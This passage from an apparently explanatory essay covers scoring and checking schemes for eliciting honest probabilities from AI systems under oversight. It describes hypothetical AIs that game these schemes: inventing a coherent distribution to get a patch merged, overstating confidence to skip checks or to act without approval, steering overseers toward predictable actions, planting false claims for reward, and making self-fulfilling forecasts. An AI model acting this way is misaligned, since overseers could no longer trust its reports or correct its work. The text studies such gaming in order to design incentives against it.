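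Coherence can be much easier to check in a tree. If no claim appears twice and no logical links connect separate branches, the overseer only needs to check each parent with its immediate subclaims. The overseer can then combine the local distributions into one for the whole tree by starting with the main claim and its subclaims, and extending each subclaim downwards using the distribution for its own part of the tree. A ten-level tree with two subclaims per parent and 1,024 leaves needs only 1,023 small checks.

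Local checks can miss inconsistencies when a claim recurs in different branches. Suppose one branch relies on "production runs the documented library version" and another relies on its negation. An agent could report 0.6 for each and pass every local check, although the two probabilities should sum to 1. The overseer would have to notice the connection and check the two reports together.

Someone may still want to use reports that conflict. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) look for the distribution closest to a set of conflicting estimates, using a loss function such as binary KL-divergence. They also characterise the facets, or flat faces, that bound the set of coherent estimates, and apply these ideas to eliciting language models' beliefs and merging expert forecasts.

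### Coherent reports from an invented distribution

An agent can pass every check by inventing a distribution and computing all its reports from it. Suppose an agent wants the patch merged and pretends that A and B are independent, each with probability 0.99. It reports 0.99 for A, 0.99 for B whether or not A holds, and 0.98 for the main claim. These reports satisfy the rules for negation, conjunction, the chain rule and total probability, even though the agent believes the main claim with probability 0.72.

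A reward for coherence alone would favour this agent over an honest but slightly careless one. If the careless agent reports 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B given A and 0.75 for the main claim, it breaks the chain rule by 0.03, even though its report on the main claim is much closer to 0.72 than the first agent's. An agent can be coherent especially easily by being certain about every claim, because any consistent story gives a coherent list of zeros and ones. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

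Checks that cover only some of the constraints are even easier to satisfy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and total probability. That forecaster would fail the chain rule check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. They warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to game it, and suggest having an adversary choose the checks.

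They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question together with logically related ones, then adjusted the answers to remove the contradictions. This made the forecaster more consistent on the kind of check the program used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. This result is compatible with the domination theorem, which guarantees a lower penalty only for the whole set of related questions. The answer to the original question can get worse, as the report on A did when it changed from 0.6 to 0.5.

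### What a contradiction reveals

An overseer can learn something from a contradiction without waiting for any outcome. If an agent gives 0.6 to both A and "not A", at least one report must be off by 0.1 or more, whatever the correct probability of A. Andrews and Sarkar prove a general version of this, in which the agent's reports are compared with every coherent set of probabilities and the largest error is recorded for each. The smallest of these recorded errors equals the largest profit per unit staked that a Dutch book can guarantee.

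This minimum can be far below the actual error. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested models on small artificial populations where they could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. In one case the correct probability was 0.694. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave 0.84 when asked a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when asked the same question as a choice between two options. The gap of 0.13 implies an average error of at least 0.065, but the actual average was 0.21, because both answers were too high. Across four systems, disagreement between such pairs of answers accounted for only 11 to 52 per cent of the average error.

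The systems also ranked differently on coherence and accuracy, so an overseer who picked the model that did better on a coherence check would have picked the less accurate one. Kev, another model that assigns probabilities to listed options, was on average closer than Jev to the correct probabilities when a question asked for the full list of outcomes. But Kev's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to about 1.51 on average, while Jev's total differed from 1 by 0.09.

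### Consistency checks on language models

Paleka and colleagues measured how well consistency predicts accuracy across a range of forecasters built on 2024 models. They used ten checks, including the four constraints above, and put each question to the model separately. Their arbitrage measure treats the model's answers as prices in a market run by a logarithmic scoring rule, and computes the largest profit a trader could guarantee. This is also the most by which a set of rival forecasts can be sure to beat the answers under the log score. For answers p and n to a claim and its negation, it equals

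−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

Answers of 0.6 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.041. A set of answers fails the check if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but give a profit of 0.057.

The original questions were 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers built 500 groups of related questions for each check and compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier penalty on the original questions.

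| Check (arbitrage measure) | Correlation with Brier penalty, platform questions | Correlation with Brier penalty, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The strong result for the chain rule is encouraging because this check matters most when an overseer multiplies probabilities up a tree. But the correlations are between forecasters, so they suggest which model to trust without showing which of its answers are wrong. Some of the correlation also arises because more capable models tend to do better at both tasks, and the researchers tested only a limited selection of models. Even o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the chain-rule check on 41 per cent of the groups built from platform questions and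 66 per cent of those from news.

Newer models are often more coherent, though they vary widely. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 overlapping questions per stock about the probabilities of the next day's returns. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier penalties differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, coherence got worse when the questions had more logical links, even when the number of questions stayed the same. It also got worse when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent.

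When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. This helps an overseer who wants probabilities that fit together, but it makes coherence weaker evidence, because a model that sees all the questions at once can make its answers consistent whether or not they are accurate. Asking the questions in separate sessions is a better test, although a model that always works from the same invented distribution would also pass.

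A model's text answers may also leave out some of what it could report. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a method for extracting coherent probabilities from a model's internal representations by requiring the estimates to obey the rules of probability. The method produced better probabilities for models whose text answers were more coherent.

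*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closest to testing a claim tree. Potash gave seven models short sets of evidence and compared each model's direct answer with the answer that the law of total probability gives from its answers about the parts. In one example, the probability that a newspaper is a careful source is 0.258. The probability that a factory will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Other items split a factual claim into subclaims joined by AND, and used invented names so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

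GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Other models had larger gaps, some of which persisted when the question was reworded. For example, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's was mostly noise that averaging several answers would reduce, while more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and came third.

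Unlike the comparisons between forecasters, this experiment shows that contradictions can help find individual errors. Within every model, larger gaps correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). Direct answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of those with small gaps. An overseer could use the gap to decide which parts of a tree to check more closely. A small gap is less reassuring if the model has a reason to mislead, because Potash's experiment did not reward the models for giving false answers that agreed with each other.

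### Does splitting a claim change its probability?

People often give a higher total probability to the parts of a claim than to the whole. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this the unpacking effect. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same cases. Tversky and Koehler argued that naming the parts draws attention to them. Their theory predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, while their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities that cover every case add up to more than 1. In later experiments, however, naming unusual examples sometimes made people judge the whole claim less likely.

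Costello and Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that random noise can explain such patterns. Suppose a person estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each case with probability d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d. For n exclusive possibilities that cover every case, the average estimates add up to 1 + (n − 2)d. The total is 1 for a claim and its negation, and grows with each further split. If a patch can be safe or fail in ten exclusive ways, an error rate of 0.02 brings the total to 1.18. An overseer who added up the ten failure probabilities would overestimate the risk.

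Zhu and Griffiths reported human-like patterns in language models' probabilities in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), and considered similar explanations based on noise and sampling. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B to classify 160 texts, each with three possible labels. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, as Tversky and Koehler's theory predicts, but Qwen's did not show this pattern. Neither model showed the unpacking effect itself, since neither gave "either of the other two labels" a higher probability than "not this label". The noise account doesn't fit Jev perfectly either, because Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 1.05 instead of 1.

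For claims joined by AND, the opposite worry is that a model will give the whole claim too high a probability compared with its parts. The extreme case is the conjunction fallacy, where the whole gets a higher probability than one of its parts. *Divergent Patterns of Probabilistic Reasoning in Humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5 sometimes made this error, even though its probabilities for claims and their negations added up to almost exactly 1.

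In Potash's experiment, when Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were asked directly about an AND claim, they tended to give a higher probability than the one computed from their answers about its parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give a lower one. Splitting the question didn't generally improve accuracy. Across all the items, the computed answer was closer to the truth only 39 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the two answers differed greatly, the computed one was closer in 64 per cent of cases for Gemini but only 28 per cent for Haiku. An overseer who finds a contradiction therefore can't assume that the direct answer is the wrong one.

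## Conditional forecasts and reports that decide what gets checked

An overseer with little time will want to check the claims the AI is least confident in, but that gives the AI a reason to overstate its confidence. If the overseer checks only claims rated below 0.9, and unchecked claims carry no penalty, an AI that believes a claim with probability 0.7 expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and none if it reports 0.95.

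A fixed penalty for unchecked claims doesn't solve the problem. An AI that believes a claim with probability 0.5 expects to lose 0.25 by reporting honestly, so the penalty must be at least 0.25 to stop it from overstating. But an AI that is certain of a claim can then report just under 0.9, be checked, and lose about 0.01 instead of 0.25.

A similar conflict arises if the judge checks everything but the report also affects something else the AI cares about. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers an AI that may act without approval only when its stated confidence is high enough. If the threshold is 0.9 and the AI's actual confidence is 0.7, reporting 0.9 adds 0.04 to its expected Brier penalty, so the AI will overstate its confidence if acting without approval is worth more to it than that. The paper treats this as the newest in a family of problems, studied since about 2010,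 in which a forecast influences a decision.

### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

In 1999 Hanson proposed decision markets, in which forecasters predict the outcome of each available action. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and forecasts about the other actions become void. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm showed that this arrangement can reward dishonesty.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells an earlier example that also works for patches. An overseer can merge one of two patches. The AI knows that patch 1 works with probability 0.5 and patch 2 with probability 0.25. The overseer merges the patch with the higher reported probability and rewards the AI with the log score of its forecast for that patch.

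| Report for patch 1 | Report for patch 2 | Overseer merges | Expected log score | Chance that the merged patch works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Patch 1 | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Patch 2 | −0.562 | 0.25 |

The AI gets a higher score by understating patch 1, because the overseer then merges patch 2, whose outcome is easier to predict. The AI's report on patch 2 is honest, and no outcome contradicts its false report on patch 1 because nobody merges that patch. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a more extreme case, in which the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes and a bad action leads to a single bad outcome for certain. Under a quadratic score, an honest forecast gets 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

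Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the decision rule is deterministic. Two possible sets of beliefs might differ only about an action that the overseer wouldn't take whichever set was reported. Both reports then lead to the same action, and both sets of beliefs give its outcomes the same probabilities, so each report's expected score is the same whichever set the AI believes. Strict propriety would require the report matching the AI's beliefs to have the higher expected score in both cases, which is impossible if the expected scores don't change.

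An overseer may need only a quasi-strictly proper scheme, in which the AI's best reports lead to the action the overseer would prefer and are honest about that action, even if they are wrong about other actions. Othman and Sandholm showed, according to Hudson, that even this is impossible with one forecaster if the overseer always takes the best-looking action and the scoring rule is symmetric (it treats all outcomes alike). Later work avoids this result by dropping one of these conditions.

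### Randomizing over every action

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) have the overseer choose an action at random, giving every action a positive probability, and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. As with randomly checked leaves, the AI then expects the same total score as if the overseer had tried every action and scored each forecast once.

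Suppose the overseer merges the better-looking patch with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. An honest AI's expected score is −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever patch is more likely to be merged. Reporting 0.2 for patch 1 lowers that patch's part of the total from −0.693 to −0.916, so lying reduces the expected score by 0.223. Randomizing isn't enough without dividing the scores, because the AI could then raise its expected score from −0.687 to −0.576 by reporting just under 0.25 for patch 1.

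Choosing actions at random can also fail to elicit honest forecasts when several forecasters share a market. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, consider a rule that picks each of two actions with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, paired with a score that is strictly proper for a single expert. But a trader in a market scoring rule earns only the change in score. If the standing forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7 and a trader agrees with both, the trader still gains by changing both to 0.75. Later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to correct this, so the decision maker can't tell which action is better. Dividing the score by the chosen action's probability prevents this manipulation, because each trader's expected payoff then no longer depends on the final choice.

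The main drawback is that the overseer must sometimes take actions it knows are bad. Chen and colleagues admit that a commitment to do so may not be credible. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that making bad actions very rare creates another problem, because the overseer's largest possible payment grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training a model on very rare actions takes a lot of data.

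These harms are much smaller when the only action is checking a claim, since an unnecessary check just wastes time. Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question, picked at random, on each exam.

The judge could therefore check every claim rated below 0.9 and one in ten of the rest, and multiply the penalties on the rest by ten. An AI that believes 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.2725 if it reports 0.95, compared with 0.21 if it reports 0.7. Without the multiplier, the judge would have to check at least 84 per cent of the highly rated claims to stop this AI from reporting 0.9. The chance of a check can depend on the reports, unlike in the scheme with fixed checking probabilities. The remaining difficulty is variance, since a false claim rated 0.95 incurs a penalty of about 9 if the lottery picks it.

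The AI doesn't need to know the checking probabilities in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters only have to trust that every action has a positive chance of being taken. The paper also extends the scheme to markets where forecasters trade securities, by dividing the payment for each winning security by the probability of the action taken.

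### Paying for good outcomes

An overseer who always wants to take the best-looking action can instead use an asymmetric rule that gives higher rewards for the outcomes the overseer wants. Othman and Sandholm themselves found such a rule for actions that either succeed or fail. Chen and Kash write it as 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails, which equals a reward of 1 for success minus the Brier penalty. An honest AI's expected reward is then the square of the success probability, or 0.25 for patch 1 and 0.0625 for patch 2, so it has an incentive to get patch 1 merged.

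Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when an expert recommends an action and the decision maker always follows the recommendation, every proper scheme, apart from some edge cases, amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's utility. Under the rule above, the AI in effect buys 2p shares for a total of p², and each share pays 1 if the patch works. Each additional share costs more than the last, so the AI stops buying when the price reaches the value it expects from a share, and the overseer can read off that value.

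The overseer can't give the expert a strict incentive to reveal anything about the recommended action's outcomes beyond their expected utility. Suppose the overseer adds a small bonus for an accurate forecast of the full range of outcomes. If two actions have the same expected utility, the expert will recommend the more predictable one, even if its expected utility is in fact very slightly lower. With only two outcomes of known value, expected utility determines the probability, so the overseer still learns it. With more outcomes, an overseer might learn how good a plan is on average without learning how likely it is to end in disaster.

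Rewarding utility also requires the overseer to say how much each outcome is worth and then measure it. Hudson considers this difficult in general and notes that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's preferences or its ability to report honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the scheme should not allow short-selling when there are several experts, since an expert who had sold shares short would profit if the project went badly.

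For the judge with a threshold of 0.9, finding a fault is the equivalent of a good outcome. Chen and Kash prove that under a proper scheme, the honest expert's expected score must be a convex function of its beliefs and must not vary with reports about actions that the decision maker won't take. One score that satisfies both conditions gives 0.01 for each checked claim, plus 0.80 if the claim is false, minus the Brier penalty. Unchecked claims score zero. If an honest AI believes a claim is true with probability q, and q is below 0.9, its expected score is (0.9 − q)². At q = 0.7 that is 0.04, compared with zero if it reported 0.95. If q is above 0.9, the AI's expected score is negative if it reports a probability low enough to trigger a check.

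The judge can therefore skip highly rated claims without rewarding exaggeration. But the AI has no reason to distinguish between 0.9 and 0.99, so if ten independent subclaims joined by AND all pass unchecked, the probability of the parent could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1. The scheme also gives larger rewards for claims that are less likely to be true. The reward is 0.16 for a claim with a 50% chance of being true and 0.81 for one the AI knows is false. If the AI also writes the claims, it can increase its reward by putting false ones into the tree.

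### Hudson's zero-sum scores

Hudson keeps both the symmetric score and the deterministic choice, but uses at least two predictors. Each forecasts the outcome of every action. The overseer takes one action, scores the forecasts for that action with a strictly proper rule, and gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. If all the predictors do equally well on an action whose outcome is easy to predict, they all receive zero, so they have nothing to gain by steering the overseer towards it.

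The overseer also needs a rule for handling conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the overseer follows an "optimistic" rule. It believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the overseer takes the action it would prefer if it knew these probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action.

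The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected score is zero in equilibrium. With two predictors, this holds because either can guarantee zero by copying the other, and one's gain is the other's loss. So a dishonest arrangement can't be an equilibrium if it would let some predictor score more than zero in expectation.

If a predictor overstates an action so much that it looks better than the best action really is, the overseer will choose an overstated action. Another predictor can then report honestly on that action and outscore the exaggerator in expectation. The honest report doesn't change the choice, because the overseer believes the more favourable forecast. For example, if both predictors give patch 2 a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.25, either can raise its expected log score by 0.253 by reporting 0.25 instead.

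Suppose nobody exaggerates in this way, but someone understates the probability for the best action. Another predictor can then report the true probability, which leads the overseer to take that action, and again earn more than zero. For example, if both predictors report 0.2 for patch 1, one that changes its report to 0.5 gets the patch merged and expects to gain 0.223. The lie that helped the predictor in Othman and Sandholm's example therefore no longer works.

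Hudson proves similar results when the overseer believes a randomly chosen predictor. Averaging the forecasts also works for two predictors if the overseer's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, one honest predictor may not move the average enough, so the result holds only if groups of predictors can change their reports together or the overseer occasionally leaves one out at random.

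A second theorem shows that any symmetric scheme with these incentives must use a zero-sum score. Hudson concludes that a training process is very unlikely to create these incentives by accident. Rewarding utility isn't a counterexample, because it treats outcomes differently and so isn't symmetric. A zero-sum score differs from a winner-take-all prize, which affects honesty in its own way.

The main theorem gives a weaker guarantee for actions that the overseer doesn't take. Predictors lose nothing by being honest about them, but usually gain nothing either. Very large errors are unstable, because a rival may be able to gain by getting the overseer to take the misjudged action. The overseer can make honesty strictly best for more actions by randomizing among those it would be willing to take, leaving out the catastrophic ones that the scheme of Chen and colleagues would have to include.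 It could also take any action on which the predictors disagree. In theory this makes honesty strictly best for every action, but even slight noise in the forecasts would make the choice practically random.

The assumption that everyone knows the true probabilities matters a great deal. Suppose both predictors know that patch 1 works with probability 0.5. Only one knows that patch 2 works with probability 0.25, and the other honestly reports 0.4. The better-informed predictor expects a score of zero if the overseer merges patch 1 and 0.05 if it merges patch 2. If the overseer averages the forecasts, this predictor can report 0.1 for patch 1. The averages become 0.30 for patch 1 and 0.325 for patch 2, so the overseer merges the worse patch. The optimistic rule prevents this lie, but if one predictor mistakenly rates patch 2 at 0.6, the overseer merges it whatever the other reports. Hudson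 lists differing information as a subject for future theoretical work, and considers it less worrying when both predictions come from the same model.

Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialized neural network determined the true probabilities. The decision maker had random preferences and was more likely to take actions with higher predicted utility. During training, Hudson deliberately let the predictors learn from their influence on the decision.

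With an ordinary score, the predictor became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took, because it learned to steer the decision maker towards actions with easily predicted outcomes. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. With a zero-sum score, both accuracy and utility kept improving. In one version, each model competed against an identical copy of itself, and in another, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two different predictions that competed. The second version was also the best at removing manipulation that a model had already learned, and it did so faster than training that removed the model's influence on the decision.

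The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more predictors. They are encouraging evidence that the incentive works in training, but two noisy predictions from one network are a weak test of what happens when predictors know different things.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A report can affect an outcome even if nobody uses it to choose between actions. Suppose the claim is "the maintainers will merge this patch by Friday", and a confident forecast encourages them to finish their review. Suppose also that if the AI reports p, the claim comes true with probability 0.56 + 0.2p. A report of 0.7 is then a fixed point, because the probability after the AI reports it is 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.7, which matches the report.

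The AI nonetheless minimises its expected Brier penalty by reporting 0.767, after which the claim has a probability of only 0.713. The expected penalty is then 0.207, compared with 0.210 at the fixed point. A slight exaggeration adds little to the penalty because the error is squared. It also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the penalty by more than the error adds.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, including some where the forecast has only a weak influence and there is just one fixed point. If the relationship between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it is 0 or 1. For a true-or-false claim under the Brier penalty, the gap between the report and the resulting probability is at most the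 strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. In the example, this bound is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, which is exactly the actual gap.

For true-or-false claims, other scoring rules can make the gap between the best report and the resulting probability as small as the overseer likes, if the overseer knows a limit on how strongly reports affect outcomes. But the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously with the probability. For example, an error near two-thirds might be penalized vastly more than the same error near one-half. A model trained on such a score could be poor at predicting probabilities where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the gap, and when reports have little influence on outcomes, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the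 gap averaged 0.10.

When several fixed points exist, the score can also favour a forecast whose effects people would want to avoid. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast by withdrawing money, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling. Under their formula for the readers' behaviour, predicting a run with certainty raises its actual probability to 0.946. That forecast has the lowest expected Brier penalty, 0.054. An honest forecast of 0.1 would lead to a run only one time in ten, but its expected penalty is higher, at 0.09.

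The incentive disappears if training holds the outcome probabilities constant while adjusting the forecast, then updates them and repeats. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind reach fixed points or come close to them. These procedures remove the reason to prefer one fixed point over another, but they don't guarantee that training ends at a good one. In the bank example, repeated retraining ends at 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it is above.

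Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible reaction to the forecast, such as the maintainers assigning one reviewer to the patch or assigning two. Because each question specifies the reaction, the forecast can't affect the outcome by changing the reaction. But if someone uses the answers to choose a reaction, Othman and Sandholm's problem returns, which is why Hudson presents zero-sum scoring as a remedy for both problems.

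### Two readings of a conditional forecast

"The probability that this works if we merge it" can mean either the share of successes among cases where the overseer chooses to merge, or the chance of success if the overseer merged regardless of what it knew. The two differ whenever something that affects the choice also affects the outcome. A score that counts only the merged cases elicits the first probability, but an overseer deciding whether to merge needs the second.

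Selective checking creates the same gap. In the running example, the AI gives the library claim B a probability of 0.8 once the judge has confirmed A. Suppose the judge glances at B and checks it only if it looks suspicious, which happens with 60 per cent of false claims and 10 per cent of true ones. The judge then checks B in 20 per cent of cases, made up of 12 per cent where B is false and 8 per cent where it is true. If the overseer scores only checked claims, the AI gets its best expected score by reporting 0.4. An overseer who multiplied this by 0.9 would give the main claim a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.72.

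In a market, the overseer's choice can depend on information that other traders bring. Suppose everyone knows that patch 1 works with probability 0.6. Patch 2 is either sound or broken, each with probability 0.5, and other traders will find out which by testing it before the market closes. The overseer will merge the patch with the higher price and void the trades on the other. Patch 2's price will rise if it is sound and fall if it is broken, so trades on it will count only if it is sound. An early trader therefore does best to forecast success for patch 2 with probability 1. If the other traders never run their tests and the overseer relies on that forecast, it will merge a patch with a 0.5 chance of working over one with a 0.6 chance.

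People have long argued about this problem in debates over futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let conditional markets choose policies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical US presidential election in which one fact, whether Kim Jong-un still rules North Korea, is linked both to who wins and to the risk of nuclear attack. The market prices then favour the wrong candidate. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people can't get causal relationships from conditional markets with almost no extra effort, and says elsewhere that voiding one of the markets distorts what people should bid. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* also argues that the success of ordinary prediction markets doesn't carry over to markets that make decisions. Defenders of futarchy can reply that biased prices are harmless when they still rank the best action first,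 which they don't in the patch example.

Hanson answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. A random choice can't depend on hidden information, so the cases where the overseer merged at random are representative of all cases. Dividing each score by the probability of the choice the overseer made, as Chen and colleagues do, has the same effect when the choice is only partly random. Suppose the overseer merges the patch with the higher price with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If every merged case counted equally, the best early forecast for patch 2 would be 0.9. With the division, sound and broken versions of the patch have equal weight, and the best forecast is 0.5. For the judge who checks suspicious claims, the simplest solution is to keep checking them but base the AI's score on a separate random sample, which brings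 the best report on B back to 0.8.

The causal reading is wrong when the overseer applies the chain rule to the main claim, because the judge is then discovering whether A holds, not making it hold. If B is more likely when A holds because careful authors do both jobs well, the AI's report should include that connection, even though adding tests to a careless author's patch wouldn't change how the library behaves.

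## Forecasters who compete with one another

A Brier penalty of 0.16 can be excellent on a hard claim and poor on an easy one. An overseer can adjust for difficulty by giving several AIs the same claims and comparing their scores. How the overseer turns that comparison into a reward determines whether the AIs still have a reason to be honest.

### Paying the difference or paying the winner

In 2004 Kilgour and Gerchak proposed zero-sum scores like Hudson's for forecasts that don't determine an action. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. If everyone reports at the same time, a forecaster can't change that average, so it still does best by reporting its belief. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that this holds even if the rivals know more than the forecaster does.

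Forecasters can gain by misreporting when each one's chance of winning a prize equals its share of their combined score. Suppose two forecasters compete under this rule, and each scores 1 − (p − y)², where p is its report and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. One believes the claim with probability 0.5, and the other will report 1. Witkowski and colleagues calculate that the first forecaster wins with probability 0.71 if it reports 0.5 and 0.74 if it reports 0.8. If the claim is false, its rival scores zero and it wins with any report below 1, so it can raise its report to score better if the claim is true.

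Most forecasting contests give the prize to whoever has the best total score. Suppose an estimator believes the library claim B with probability 0.8 and expects its only rival to report 0.9. If it reports 0.8, it has the better score only when B is false, so it wins with probability 0.2. If it reports 0.91, it wins whenever B is true, which has probability 0.8. If the overseer instead paid the difference between the scores, reporting 0.91 rather than 0.8 would lower the estimator's expected payoff by 0.012.

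Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, work out what happens when both forecasters play strategically. A claim's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. One forecaster knows which, and the other believes 0.5. If the informed forecaster believes 0.3, it reports 0 in equilibrium, and the uninformed one reports 0 or 1 at random. Half the time both report 0 and have equal chances of winning. The other half of the time, the informed forecaster wins if the claim is false. Its chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it reported 0.3. The overseer therefore gets only a 0 or 1 from each forecaster, and the uninformed one's report is random.

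The strategies are stranger with two claims. Suppose the informed forecaster assigns each claim a probability of 0.4. In equilibrium, it reports 0.5 for both with probability 0.375, and otherwise reports 0 for one and 0.5 for the other. It wins 56 per cent of the time. If it reported 0.4 for both against the same opponent, it would win only 44 per cent of the time, even though it knows more than its opponent.

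### Why weak forecasters exaggerate and leaders hedge

Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's average score but makes its scores more variable. A forecaster that believes and reports 0.5 always has a Brier penalty of 0.25. If it reports 0.9 instead, its penalty is 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half. The average penalty rises to 0.41, but a forecaster that expects to lose with an ordinary score needs some chance of a very good one to win.

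A forecaster that is far ahead has the opposite problem, since it can lose the prize only through bad luck. It can protect its lead by moving its reports towards its rivals', so that a run of surprising outcomes hurts everyone's scores about equally. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when winning.

Real contestants do take their competitors into account. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to forecast US college basketball games. He said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such contestants also spend effort predicting each other when they could have spent it on their forecasts.

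### Contests with many claims

Monroe and colleagues prove that these distortions don't always fade as the number of claims grows. Many people have assumed that they do, because luck matters less when there are more claims. In the counterexample, one forecaster knows the probability of every claim and its rivals know nothing. Suppose the claims are worded so that each has probability 0.9, but the rivals can't tell and report 0.5.

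If the informed forecaster reports 0.9 throughout, it wins when more than 70 per cent of the claims turn out true; if it reports 0.7, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. Monroe and colleagues show that with at least 32 claims, reporting 0.7 on every claim is strictly better than any set of reports within 0.04 of the forecaster's beliefs (as a root-mean-square distance), provided the rivals are also roughly honest. However many claims there are, this contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest.

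The gain from hedging is tiny here. With 32 claims and rivals who all report 0.5, the informed forecaster wins 99.92 per cent of the time if it reports honestly and over 99.999 per cent if it hedges. An AI in training might never learn to exploit such a small difference. But the prize also gives it almost no reason to report 0.9. An overseer who used the reports of 0.7 would be badly misled about every claim.

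Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two competing forecasters are approximately honest. Each must be quite uncertain about how their scores will compare and must believe its chance of winning is roughly between 20 and 80 per cent. One more point then adds about the same amount to a forecaster's chance of winning whether it is slightly ahead or slightly behind, so maximising the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. The bound on how far reports can differ from beliefs shrinks with the fourth root of the number of claims, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many claims.

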